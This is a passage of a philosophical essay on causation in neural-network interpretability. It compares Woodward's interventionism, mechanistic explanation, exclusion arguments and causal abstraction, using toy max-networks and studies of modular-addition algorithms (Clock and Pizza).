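Critics object that Woodward's theory is circular, since intervening on something already means causing it to change. Woodward accepts that his theory doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler. He replies that one can check the four conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y, so an experiment can still settle the question. The conditions are unusually easy to meet in a neural network, where a researcher can overwrite one number and let the network compute the rest.

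The theory also distinguishes total causes from direct ones. X may affect Y by two routes that cancel out, so that changing X leaves Y the same. X is still a direct cause if Y changes when one changes X and holds everything else fixed, including whatever lies on the other route.

This happens in network B, which computes b + ReLU(a − b). On (7, 5), raising b to 6 has no total effect, because B still returns 7. But B uses b twice, first subtracting it from a and then adding it at the end. If a researcher holds the hidden unit at 2 and raises b to 6, the output rises to 8. In network A, which computes a + ReLU(b − a), the hidden unit is 0 on (7, 5), and holding it there while raising b to 6 still gives 7.

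Experiments that change only the inputs measure total effects, which are the same in A and B. A how-explanation also gives the direct effects, which differ between A and B. Premise 1 therefore provides a clear sense in which a how-explanation contains causal information that a what-explanation lacks.

### Mechanisms without gaps

In Millière and Buckner's account, a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, how the parts affect each other, and how their organisation produces the system's behaviour. Someone who knows this can see where to intervene to control the system, which a description of the behaviour or a general law would not show. A person who knows only that a clock loses ten minutes a day can correct for it when reading the time, but repairing the clock requires knowing how its parts work together.

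Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and require a continuous causal chain from input to output "without any unexplained gaps", which they contrast with explaining ice cream sales by their correlation with temperature. Rabiza (2026) applies a similar idea, "explaining why by explaining how", a slogan from the philosophy of science, to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*.

However, these authors argue for mechanisms in general, not for parameters in particular. Millière and Buckner write that staring at a model's parameters will not reveal how it performs so well, and that even a complete formula for the network would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a specific context. Most of the experiments they describe change activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as faithful if the intermediate activations it gives match the model's at each layer, and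 they add that the variables worth finding are generally neither neurons nor parameters. Rabiza includes neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns among the possible parts of a mechanism, and treats setting the parameters as a condition that must be met before the mechanism starts. These arguments support how-explanations, which need both activations and weights, but they do not show that weights are better causes than activations.

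The demand for an unbroken chain also fits poorly with premise 1. It resembles the requirement in older process theories that a continuous physical process connect a cause to its effect. Woodward's theory has no such requirement. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. The failure counts as a cause of the death by Woodward's test, because watering the plant would have saved it, but not under process theories, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant.

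Networks contain similar cases. On (7, 5), the unit in A holds 0 and contributes nothing to the output. By Woodward's test, A still returned 7 rather than 8 because the unit held 0 rather than 1. Anyone who accepts premise 1 can therefore call an explanation with gaps incomplete, but not less causal.

Whether an explanation has gaps also depends on its purpose. Rabiza points out that mechanistic explanations stop at parts that a field finds unproblematic. A layer-by-layer account may have no gaps for one reader but many for another who wants to follow each multiplication.

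### Activations are causes too

Bushnaq and colleagues argue for premise 2 partly from the form of an explanation. A transcoder's replacement layers are wider than the original ones and often use different nonlinear functions, so they are difficult to relate to the network's own weights. They can also carry out computations that the original architecture could not. Parameter components don't have this problem, because any combination of them is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

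This is a good reason to be careful with replacement models, but it doesn't show that activations are only results. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, patching one activation made the model place the Colosseum in Paris. The activation was the result of earlier steps and a cause of later ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this causal role in their definition of a representation. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the model treat an input without the property as if it had it.

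In Woodward's theory, activations are more obvious causes than weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal reading of an equation such as Y = aX + U, where U stands for other influences, is that an intervention that raises X by 1 will raise Y by a. In a network, X would be an activation and a would be a weight. The weight describes how strongly X affects Y, and it becomes a cause itself only if one also treats it as something that could change.

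Treating weights this way is reasonable, since training changes them and engineers can edit them, but it gives the weight and the activation the same status. On input (7, 5), B multiplies the unit's activation of 2 by its output weight of 1, which adds 2 to the output. Halving either number would halve that contribution, so it can't be divided into a part from the weight and a part from the activation.

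A better defence of premise 2 is that a weight applies to every input. Doubling B's output weight has the same effect as setting the unit to 4 on (7, 5) and to 8 on (9, 5). To reproduce this edit by changing activations, a researcher would need a different change for almost every input where the unit is active. The weights therefore summarise an unlimited number of facts about what would happen if someone changed the activations. This makes them very informative, but activations are still causes.

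### The same parameters for every answer

B returns 7 for the input (7, 5) and 5 for the input (5, 5). Its parameters are the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain the difference. *What Caused What?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) makes a related point about AlphaGo, a neural network that beat human champions at Go. One can record all of its parameters and every state it passes through and still not know why it chose a particular move.

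They distinguish general causation (whether one type of event tends to bring about another) from actual causation (what caused one particular event). Asking which part of the pattern on the board led to AlphaGo's move is a question about actual causation. In their formal method, the possible causes are states of the system's elements at a particular moment, and the rules connecting the elements determine what would have happened if those states had been different.

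Defenders of how-explanations can reply that their explanations also use the input. Someone who knows the steps that B follows can put in 7 and 5 and calculate the result. The weights can also help identify the cause in a single case, especially when a system has a backup. Suppose one gene produces a trait, and a second, normally inactive gene takes over if the first fails. Disabling the first gene doesn't change the trait, even though that gene was producing it. A geneticist can reveal the first gene's role by keeping the second inactive while disabling the first.

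A network with a backup would pass a simple ablation test in the same misleading way. An account of its weights could show which other part would take over, and so which two parts to ablate together. This reply succeeds, but only for an explanation that combines parameters with the activations on a particular input. The parameters alone would still not explain why B returned 7 this time.

### What-if questions about new inputs and edits

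Premise 3 is strongest for inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose B had another unit that computes ReLU(a − 100) and subtracts the result from the output. As long as a is at most 100, this unit outputs 0 and the network behaves exactly like B. On (150, 5), the network returns 5 + 145 − 50 = 100 instead of 150. Records of activations on smaller numbers would not reveal this, but someone who read the weights would see the threshold at 100 and could work out what happens above it.

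But this advantage depends on reading the weights, and today's parameter decompositions also learn from data. If a were below 100 in every training example, removing the extra unit's weights would never change the output. A method such as VPD would then tend to count those weights as unneeded on every example. They would still be part of the total, but the explanation would give readers no reason to look at them. Bushnaq and colleagues' hope of predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data is therefore a reasonable aim for a complete how-explanation, but decomposing the parameters does not guarantee it.

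Control over a model is evidence of causal knowledge only when a person used that knowledge to choose the change. Someone who knows that B's output weight is 1 can predict that changing it to 2 will give 9 on (7, 5), and the emoticon edit was predictable in the same way. Fine-tuning on enough examples had fewer side effects than that edit, but it provided no explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues see more promise for hand edits where labelled training data are hard to get or where people need to understand the edit.

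They also suggest using the pieces to study training. Each training step is a small change to the parameters, so a researcher could describe it as strengthening some pieces, weakening others and adding something new. This is only a proposal so far, but it might reveal what a model learned from a batch of examples, which activations alone do not show.

An account of the parameters also leaves open what the inputs stand for, as the example of sorting fruit or patients showed. A well-trained network must carry traces of its training data in its weights, and these might help someone work out what the numbers mean. But training preserves only what helps with the task, so much of what matters to people may be missing. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret each of their pieces partly by looking at the texts on which it is active. Without such examples, a researcher could predict the network's numerical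 outputs but couldn't tell whether they were good news for the patient.

### When a what-explanation is more than a correlation

Millière and Buckner illustrate premise 4 with block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out from the ripples what word the letters spell, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word or does anything with it.

The same doubt applies to probes, but only when researchers use them alone. Millière and Buckner also describe a method by Ravfogel and others that turns probes into a causal test. A researcher trains a linear probe for some property, removes the information the probe uses, and trains another probe on what is left. After enough rounds, no linear probe can find the property. If the model then performs worse at its task, this is evidence that it was using the removed information.

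A version of this method tests whether the language model BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between singular and plural verbs. In "the keys that the man holds are here", "are" has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer "man". The researchers changed the activations so that they wrongly indicated that a word was inside or outside the relative clause, then checked whether the model made more or fewer agreement errors. A what-explanation that survives such a test names a cause by Woodward's standard, even if nobody knows how the weights use it.

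But Woodward's conditions also show how such a test can go wrong. Overwriting an activation is a clean intervention on that activation, but perhaps not on the property it supposedly represents. If the activation also carries other information, the output may change because of that information, just as patients given a drug may recover because of their expectations. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they don't have to choose a replacement value for an activation, because they work with parameters. But removing a piece of the parameters can also affect several things at once if the piece has more than one function.

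Premise 4 also applies to how-explanations. Claude's account of carrying the 1 described steps, and so did the six-piece account of why a model predicted "her", which failed under attack. The important difference is whether anyone has tested an explanation by intervening, which researchers can do for both kinds.

### Why B returned 7 and not 5

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps to reconcile these positions. His *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) uses the example of a computer's cursor. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they make moving the mouse have that effect.

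Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give a stranger example. On a warm day, a friend's garage door opens. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. One could describe every physical step and still wonder why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

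Now suppose someone asks why B returned 7 and not 5 on the input (7, 5). Each of these changes would have produced 5:

| Part of B | Actual value | Changed value | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input a | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden unit | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Hidden unit's output weight | 1 | 0 | 5 |

"Because a was 7" gives the triggering cause, and the unit's value is a later step in the chain that a started. "Because the unit's output weight is 1 and not 0" gives a structuring cause. All three answers pass Woodward's test and are compatible, and the right one depends on which comparison the questioner has in mind. A user who wonders why this input got a different answer from (5, 5) needs to know about a, while an engineer comparing B with a copy whose unit is disconnected needs to know about the weight.

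Strictly speaking, the weight may not be the structuring cause. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) says that when a thermostat turns on a heater, the structuring cause is the past actions of the person who connected them. On this reading, the structuring cause in a network would be the training that set the weight to 1, and the weight would be the lasting condition that training produced.

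The difference matters if two copies of B have the same weights, but one learned them in training and an engineer typed them into the other. Any given intervention on the finished networks would have the same result on both. Ludwig raises a similar problem for Dretske's theory of human action. If we learned that a person had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what they did by their beliefs and desires, even though they had no history of learning. We need B's weights to predict what it will do, and its training explains why it has those weights.

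Dretske's theory also suggests how the contents of activations might help explain the weights. In his account of conditioning, a rat gets food for pressing a lever only when a light is on. An internal state that indicates that the light is on then comes to control the pressing because of what it indicates. Similarly, training might strengthen the output weight of B's unit because the unit tracks how far a exceeds b, and adding that amount reduces the error. What the unit represents would then partly explain why the weight has its value.

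### Four meanings of "more causal"

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "more causal" means. It could mean that researchers can intervene more readily on the things an explanation refers to. The argument doesn't establish this, because researchers can change inputs, activations and weights. Changing an activation is often more precise than changing a weight, because it affects only one run and leaves the model unchanged.

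"More causal" can also mean that the explanation is more stable, so that it still holds when circumstances change. The apparent advantage of how-explanations here comes mostly from comparing a general how-explanation with a what-explanation of a single case. For B, the how-explanation "add the unit's value to b" holds for every input, while the what-explanation "raising a raises the output" is true only when a is at least as large as b. But "B returns the larger number" is also a what-explanation, and it holds for every input. The effect of a particular weight, however, depends on the input. Changing B's output weight from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 2 on (7, 5) and by 4 on (9, 5), and leaves it unchanged on (5, 7).

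"More causal" can also mean more specific. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses the difference in biology between causes that instruct a process and causes that only permit it. The presence of one protein can trigger the formation of a whole body part, but it acts as a switch. A cause is more specific when different values of it lead to different values of the effect. With b at 5, setting a to 6, 7 or 8 makes B return 6, 7 or 8, so a is a highly specific cause. An output weight that can only be 0 or 1 acts more like the switch. If an engineer can set the weight to any positive value w, the output on (7, 5) is 5 + 2w, so the weight is specific too. But in ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so all the differences between a deterministic network's answers come from its inputs.

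The remaining meaning of "more causal" is "more complete", and in this sense the argument succeeds. Like a good what-explanation, a correct how-explanation of B gives the effects of changing the inputs, but it also gives the effects of changing the unit or any of the weights. It shows the routes by which b affects the output and where those effects cancel. It therefore contains more causal information, although the causes in a well-tested what-explanation are just as real.

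So far, how-explanations this complete exist only for very small networks. The attribution graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues drew for their language model still have gaps by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard.

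## Whether a high-level description can be just as causal

The explanation "B returned 7 because 7 is larger" mentions no units or weights. But B's weights and intermediate values are enough to produce the output, so the fact that 7 is larger may seem to have no causal role. Philosophers have debated the same worry about minds and brains for decades, and their answers help settle how much detail a how-explanation needs.

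### The exclusion argument

The best-known version of this worry is Jaegwon Kim's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as a conflict between four principles, using the example of Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one.

- Mental causation: some events have mental causes. Jennie's desire causes her to eat.
- Physical completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For Jennie's arm movements, this is activity in her nerves and muscles.
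- Irreducibility: mental causes are distinct from physical ones. One reason for thinking so is that humans and sharks can share a hunger for fish although their neural activity differs.
- Exclusion: an event has at most one sufficient cause at a time, except in special cases, as when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning set fire to the same house.

Each principle is plausible on its own, but together they seem to imply that Jennie's desire causes nothing. Kim proposes giving up irreducibility, so that the desire can be a cause only by being a physical state.

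Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, sets out the argument in steps that also apply to network B. On (7, 5), the high-level property is that the first input is larger, and the high-level result is that B chose its first input. The low-level state consists of the two inputs, the weights and the unit's value of 2, and the low-level result is an output of 7. The high-level property can cause the choice only by causing the output of 7. But the low-level state is already sufficient for that output, so if nothing has two sufficient causes, the high-level property causes nothing.

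If this argument worked, it would also show that the parameters aren't the real causes. A chip stores each weight as a pattern of electric charges, which are sufficient for what the chip does next, and the charges in turn depend on particles. Block objects that Kim's reasoning would leave no causal power at any level above basic physics. On that reasoning, if matter had no lowest level, nothing would cause anything, so whether cancer ever causes death would be an open question in physics. Block concludes that the exclusion principle is false. Raatikainen (2018) argues that Kim's argument does not fit any systematic theory of causation.

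### What made the difference

Causes at different levels need not compete under Woodward's test, which is whether changing the cause would change the effect. List and Menzies (2008) develop a similar reply in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*. On their account, a property makes the difference to an effect if the effect occurs when the property is present and would not have occurred without it. A low-level state therefore excludes a high-level cause in some cases but not others. They derive the conditions for exclusion and argue that one important version of the exclusion principle supports high-level causes.

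Suppose someone wants to know why B returned its first input on (7, 5). Without that exact low-level state, b might have been 4.9 and the unit 2.1, and B would still have returned its first input. If the first input had not been larger, B would have returned the second, so the first input's larger size made the difference, rather than the exact state. In a similar example from Block, Cain and Abel would have consisted of different molecules if they had eaten different food for ten years, but Cain would still have strangled Abel.

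If the question is instead why B returned exactly 7, the exact value of a matters, because B would have returned 7.1 if a had been 7.1. The exact value of b still doesn't matter, as long as it is below 7.

### Causes that are too specific

Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither too specific nor too general. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was sufficient, but crimson would have worked too, so "because the triangle was red" is a better explanation than "because the triangle was scarlet". "Because the triangle was coloured" would be too general, since the pigeon would have ignored a green one.

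Exact weights can be too specific in the same way. B and the rescaled network D both have the form

b + w·ReLU(k(a − b))

The strength of the connections into the unit is k, and the weight out of it is w. B has k = 1 and w = 1, and D has k = 2 and w = ½. On (7, 5) the output is 5 + 2wk, which equals 7 whenever wk = 1. Explaining D's answer by k = 2 and w = ½ is like citing scarlet, and explaining it by wk = 1 is like citing red. Similarly, doubling the writing direction U of a piece in parameter decomposition and halving its reading direction V leaves the piece unchanged.

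Here too, how specific the cause should be depends on the effect. If the output goes to a smoke alarm that sounds when it exceeds 6, any product greater than ½ would have set off the alarm on this input.

Proportionality is better understood as a guide to choosing among several true causal explanations than as a test for causes. It does not rule out exact weights as causes, since D's output weight passes Woodward's test just as B's does.

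It also needs a limit on which properties can count as causes. Suppose the pigeon also pecks whenever a bell rings. Then "the triangle was red or a bell rang" fits the pecking more exactly than "the triangle was red", but it is a strange cause to give when no bell rang. A researcher who is free to define high-level properties in any way can make almost anything fit, and this problem is more serious when researchers match algorithms to networks.

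### Program and process explanations

Around 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a compromise between Kim's view and its opposite. In their terms, a process explanation identifies the property that produced the effect. A program explanation identifies a property whose presence ensured that some such property would be there. Suppose boiling water cracks a closed flask. The process explanation is that a particular molecule hit the glass hard enough to break a bond. The program explanation is that the water was so hot that some molecule was practically certain to do so.

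"It chose 7 because 7 is larger" is a program explanation of networks A, B, C and D. On (7, 5), A's unit holds 0 and B's holds 2, and neither value is the fact that 7 is larger. But given how each network works, that fact ensures that some process produces 7. The program explanation therefore shows that the answer didn't depend on B's particular steps, which an account of those steps doesn't show.

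A program explanation can still be false. In the network that always repeats its first input, the fact that 7 is larger ensures nothing.

A statement can be a program explanation in one comparison and a process explanation in another. "B subtracts b from a and adds any excess to b" describes the process behind "7 is larger". For an engineer who studies the chip, the same statement is a program explanation, because the subtraction ensures that some suitable pattern of charges occurs but the statement doesn't specify which. Jackson and Pettit do not think program properties produce the effect themselves. But if only the lowest-level process produces the effect, then the weights don't produce it either, just as the fact that 7 is larger doesn't.

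### Matching an algorithm to a network

These philosophical replies leave open how to tell whether a particular high-level description fits a particular network. Causal abstraction gives a precise test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a version in which a causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. Running the model gives every variable a value. The simplest intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value.

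Let L be the low-level model, here the network, and H the high-level model, here the proposed algorithm. A map τ (tau) translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω (omega) translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The two models match if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention into those terms and run the algorithm with it. Both methods give the same result.

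Let H be an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the excess e, which is a − b if that is positive and 0 otherwise. H returns b + e. For D, the map τ keeps the inputs and the output unchanged and halves the unit's value. If b is 5 and a researcher sets the unit to 2, D returns 5 + ½·2 = 6. The translated intervention sets e to 1, and H returns 5 + 1 = 6. H also fits B, with a map that leaves the unit's value unchanged. H is therefore just as causal as either network for every what-if question about the inputs and the unit, although it contains none of their weights.

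An even simpler high-level model has only an input and an output. The Stanford AI Lab points out in a blog post that methods such as LIME, which use only inputs and outputs, amount to causal abstraction with two variables. A what-explanation such as "B returns the larger number" is then a coarse, two-variable abstraction, while a how-explanation also has variables between the input and the output.

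### Swapping partial sums

The main experiment in this research is activation patching, here called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on a base input, replaces an activation with its value from a source input, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, without error. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result in a certain unit, and then adds z. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), the source's partial sum is 9. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the unit's value in the base run with its value from the source run should give 9 + 3 = 12.

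If the network returns 12, the hypothesis passes, but the test is weaker than it looks. A network that computes y + z first would store 11 on the source, and swapping that in would give 1 + 11 = 12 as well. Each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number, so the result shows only how many of the numbers the swap replaced. The Stanford AI Lab uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which separates the two hypotheses:

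| What the swapped unit stores | Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |

Even the better pair gives 12 for both y + z and x alone, so researchers need many pairs. They summarise the results as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If a unit stores y + z and a researcher wrongly believes it stores x + y, the prediction is right only when z − x is the same in the base and the source. For numbers drawn at random from 0 to 9, that happens 6.7% of the time. The network still adds perfectly, so its ordinary accuracy of 100% would not reveal the mistake.

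### Finding the variable in a trained network

In the adder, the researcher already has a unit in mind, but a trained network may spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought in children and animals. Each problem shows two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

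A small network can be built by hand to follow this algorithm. Each object is represented by a number, and two of the network's units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These values are equal only if the first two objects match, so the mapping combines the two units into one variable, "the first pair matches".

Researchers who looked for such groups of neurons in a trained network found none. They did find the algorithm using distributed alignment search, which rotates the space of activations so that each variable corresponds to certain directions instead of certain neurons. The researcher chooses how many dimensions each variable gets, and training adjusts the rotation until swaps along those dimensions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

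*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a high-level description and a network under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. To show this, a researcher must also assign each variable its own separate part of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that more than one mapping can connect the same two models, apart from the possibility that several circuits fit one network.

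### What happens when any mapping is allowed

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the mapping to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, an algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs the task. The match covers all interchange interventions, including combinations of them. Their proof makes five assumptions:

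- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Since every input produces unique activations, a complex enough mapping can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would return after a swap, and set the activations so that the network returns it. The mapping then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

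Network A shows why the proof needs the assumption that different inputs produce different activations. After its first step, A keeps only a and the value of its unit, so it holds 7 and 0 on both (7, 5) and (7, 3). In B's algorithm, swapping the excess from (7, 3) into a run on (7, 5) gives 5 + 4 = 9. No mapping lets a swap produce 9 in A, because A's activations are identical in both runs. Large networks probably lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption if one ignores rounding.

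For the task with two pairs of objects, the researchers trained a network with three layers of 16 units, which answered more than 99% of problems correctly. With linear mappings, the match to the obvious algorithm was good in the early layers but much worse in the third. With non-linear mappings, it was nearly perfect in all three. The experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which the proof did not cover. On a network with random weights, the most complex mappings reached a match of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

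One algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object before doing anything else, stayed near 50% accuracy with all three kinds of mapping. The non-linear mapping reached over 99% accuracy on its training data when fitted to only 1,000 examples, but never exceeded 55% when fitted to 1.28 million. A perfect mapping may therefore exist in theory but be too complicated to learn.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. As in the Mary and John example, the models had to supply the name that had appeared only once. The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and returns the other. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear mappings matched the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently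 complex mapping gave a near-perfect match at every stage. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

A further test used names that were not in the data used to fit the mapping. The match to the untrained 410-million-parameter model disappeared, while the trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear mapping and fairly well with a linear one. This suggests that the mapping for the untrained model had depended on particular names, and that testing mappings on new cases could solve the problem.

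### Which mappings to allow

Restricting mappings to linear ones would rule out the most contrived matches, but networks may sometimes represent information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes which symbol appears and its length encodes the symbol's position in the sequence, so the same symbol at several positions lies along one line in activation space. The researchers know of no large pretrained language model in which interventions have confirmed a similar representation. Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma, because a linear restriction may hide real structure, while dropping it can make the analysis meaningless.

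*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can mislead too, because some of them link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the grammatical gender of a subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexible mappings, but the more flexible linear mappings made such false pathways more likely.

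Geiger and colleagues respond to Sutter's result by accepting that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping connects to it. With such a mapping, a researcher can work out how to produce any change that the algorithm describes, which is all that an interventionist account of causation requires. They see no further requirement for explaining one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

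But people usually also want to know how the system will behave on new inputs or after more training, and for these purposes Geiger and colleagues think the mapping matters a great deal. Suppose a child learns the task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows that point up or down. This prediction is reasonable only if the child's way of processing arrows feeds into the same comparison. A mapping tailored to shapes and faces would give no reason to expect that it does.

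Their own example of a borderline case is a circuit that stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but not whether the second pair matches. The two stored values determine the missing one. To make this circuit behave as if the first pair did not match, a researcher has to change the first stored value and also rewire the second stored value so that it is true exactly when the second pair does not match. The algorithm that checks both pairs therefore fits the circuit, although many people would deny that the circuit follows it.

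Geiger and colleagues are right that this mapping provides control. But if "implements" covers every such case, the word no longer helps identify which method a network uses. A how-explanation should therefore meet the stricter standard and include a mapping that someone can state briefly and apply to inputs that weren't used to find it. The mapping doesn't have to be linear, but the more complicated it is, the more evidence it needs from new cases.

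### The right level for a how-explanation

For most purposes, the excess is the right level at which to describe B and D. Someone who knows that each network computes the excess and adds it to b can predict the output for any input and the result of an ablation without knowing the individual weights. To predict the result of a swap, they only need to know the scale of the unit as well.

The difference in scale between B and D does matter for other changes. Adding 0.1 to the output weight makes B return 7.2 on (7, 5), while D returns 7.4. Further training could also change the two networks differently, because the usual update to the output weight is proportional to the unit's value, which is 2 in B and 4 in D. An explanation that leaves out the scale cannot predict either result. Someone who plans only to use the network, without changing it, needs no intermediate variable.

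The right level of description is therefore the highest one that still predicts the results of the relevant changes. A how-explanation must also predict the results of changing the network's intermediate steps, so "it returns the larger number" is too high and a list of weights is usually too low. An explanation at the level in between still needs the parameters as evidence. B's weights show that its unit computes a − b and replaces negative results with zero, but a successful swap alone doesn't show whether the network computes the excess or the researcher's mapping does.

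## Networks that give the same answers by different algorithms

The four networks that return the larger of two numbers were designed to take different steps. Training can also produce networks that give the same answers by different steps, without anyone intending it. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. A researcher can check every possible input for this task, so a disagreement about the networks can't be due to missing data.

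### Numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these examples and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

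The researchers then worked out from the weights and activations what the network had learned. It gives each number a an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency, and it stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It combines the angles of the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

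Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Sums past 113 need no extra step, because a full turn returns to the same angle.

At a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network separates them more widely by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, and with equal weights its total over all five is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

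This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

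### The Clock and the Pizza

A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this procedure the Clock and described another, the Pizza, that some networks seemed to use instead. In the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle and computes its answer from that average, which lies inside the circle.

On a 12-hour clock with frequency 1, each hour is 30°. To add 1 and 3, both procedures start from the points (0.87, 0.50) and (0, 1). The Clock multiplies:

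- cosine of the sum: 0.87·0 − 0.50·1 = −0.50
- sine of the sum: 0.50·0 + 0.87·1 = 0.87

The point (−0.50, 0.87) is at 120°, which is 4 o'clock.

The Pizza takes the average, (0.43, 0.75). This is at 60°, half the angle it needs. To double the angle, it can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t:

- first coordinate: 0.43 − 0.75 = −0.32
- second coordinate: (|0.43 + 0.75| − |0.43 − 0.75|)/√2 = 0.61

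The point (−0.32, 0.61) is at about 117°, and the nearest hour is again 4. The trained networks Zhong and colleagues examined use a more complicated version of this approximation.

The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the inputs, which a transformer can do with its attention. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the Pizza has a weakness. The hours 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. So is the average of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. This shows in the scores:

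Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is 1 when the two numbers are equal and shrinks to 0 when they are opposite each other on the circle. A network can make up for this by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used the formulas to tell apart two networks that add perfectly on a 59-hour clock. One was a standard transformer. In the other, they held the attention constant so that it could not multiply.

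| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry compares the effects of making the same small change to the first number's stored point and to the second's. The two effects are identical in the Pizza, because only the average of the points matters, but differ in the Clock, because it multiplies each point by coordinates of the other. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the correct answer depends mostly on how far apart the two numbers are, which is expected in the Pizza because of its extra factor.

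When the constant-attention network was cut down to one circle at a time, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs at certain distances from each other, and the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The standard network did not fail at particular distances.

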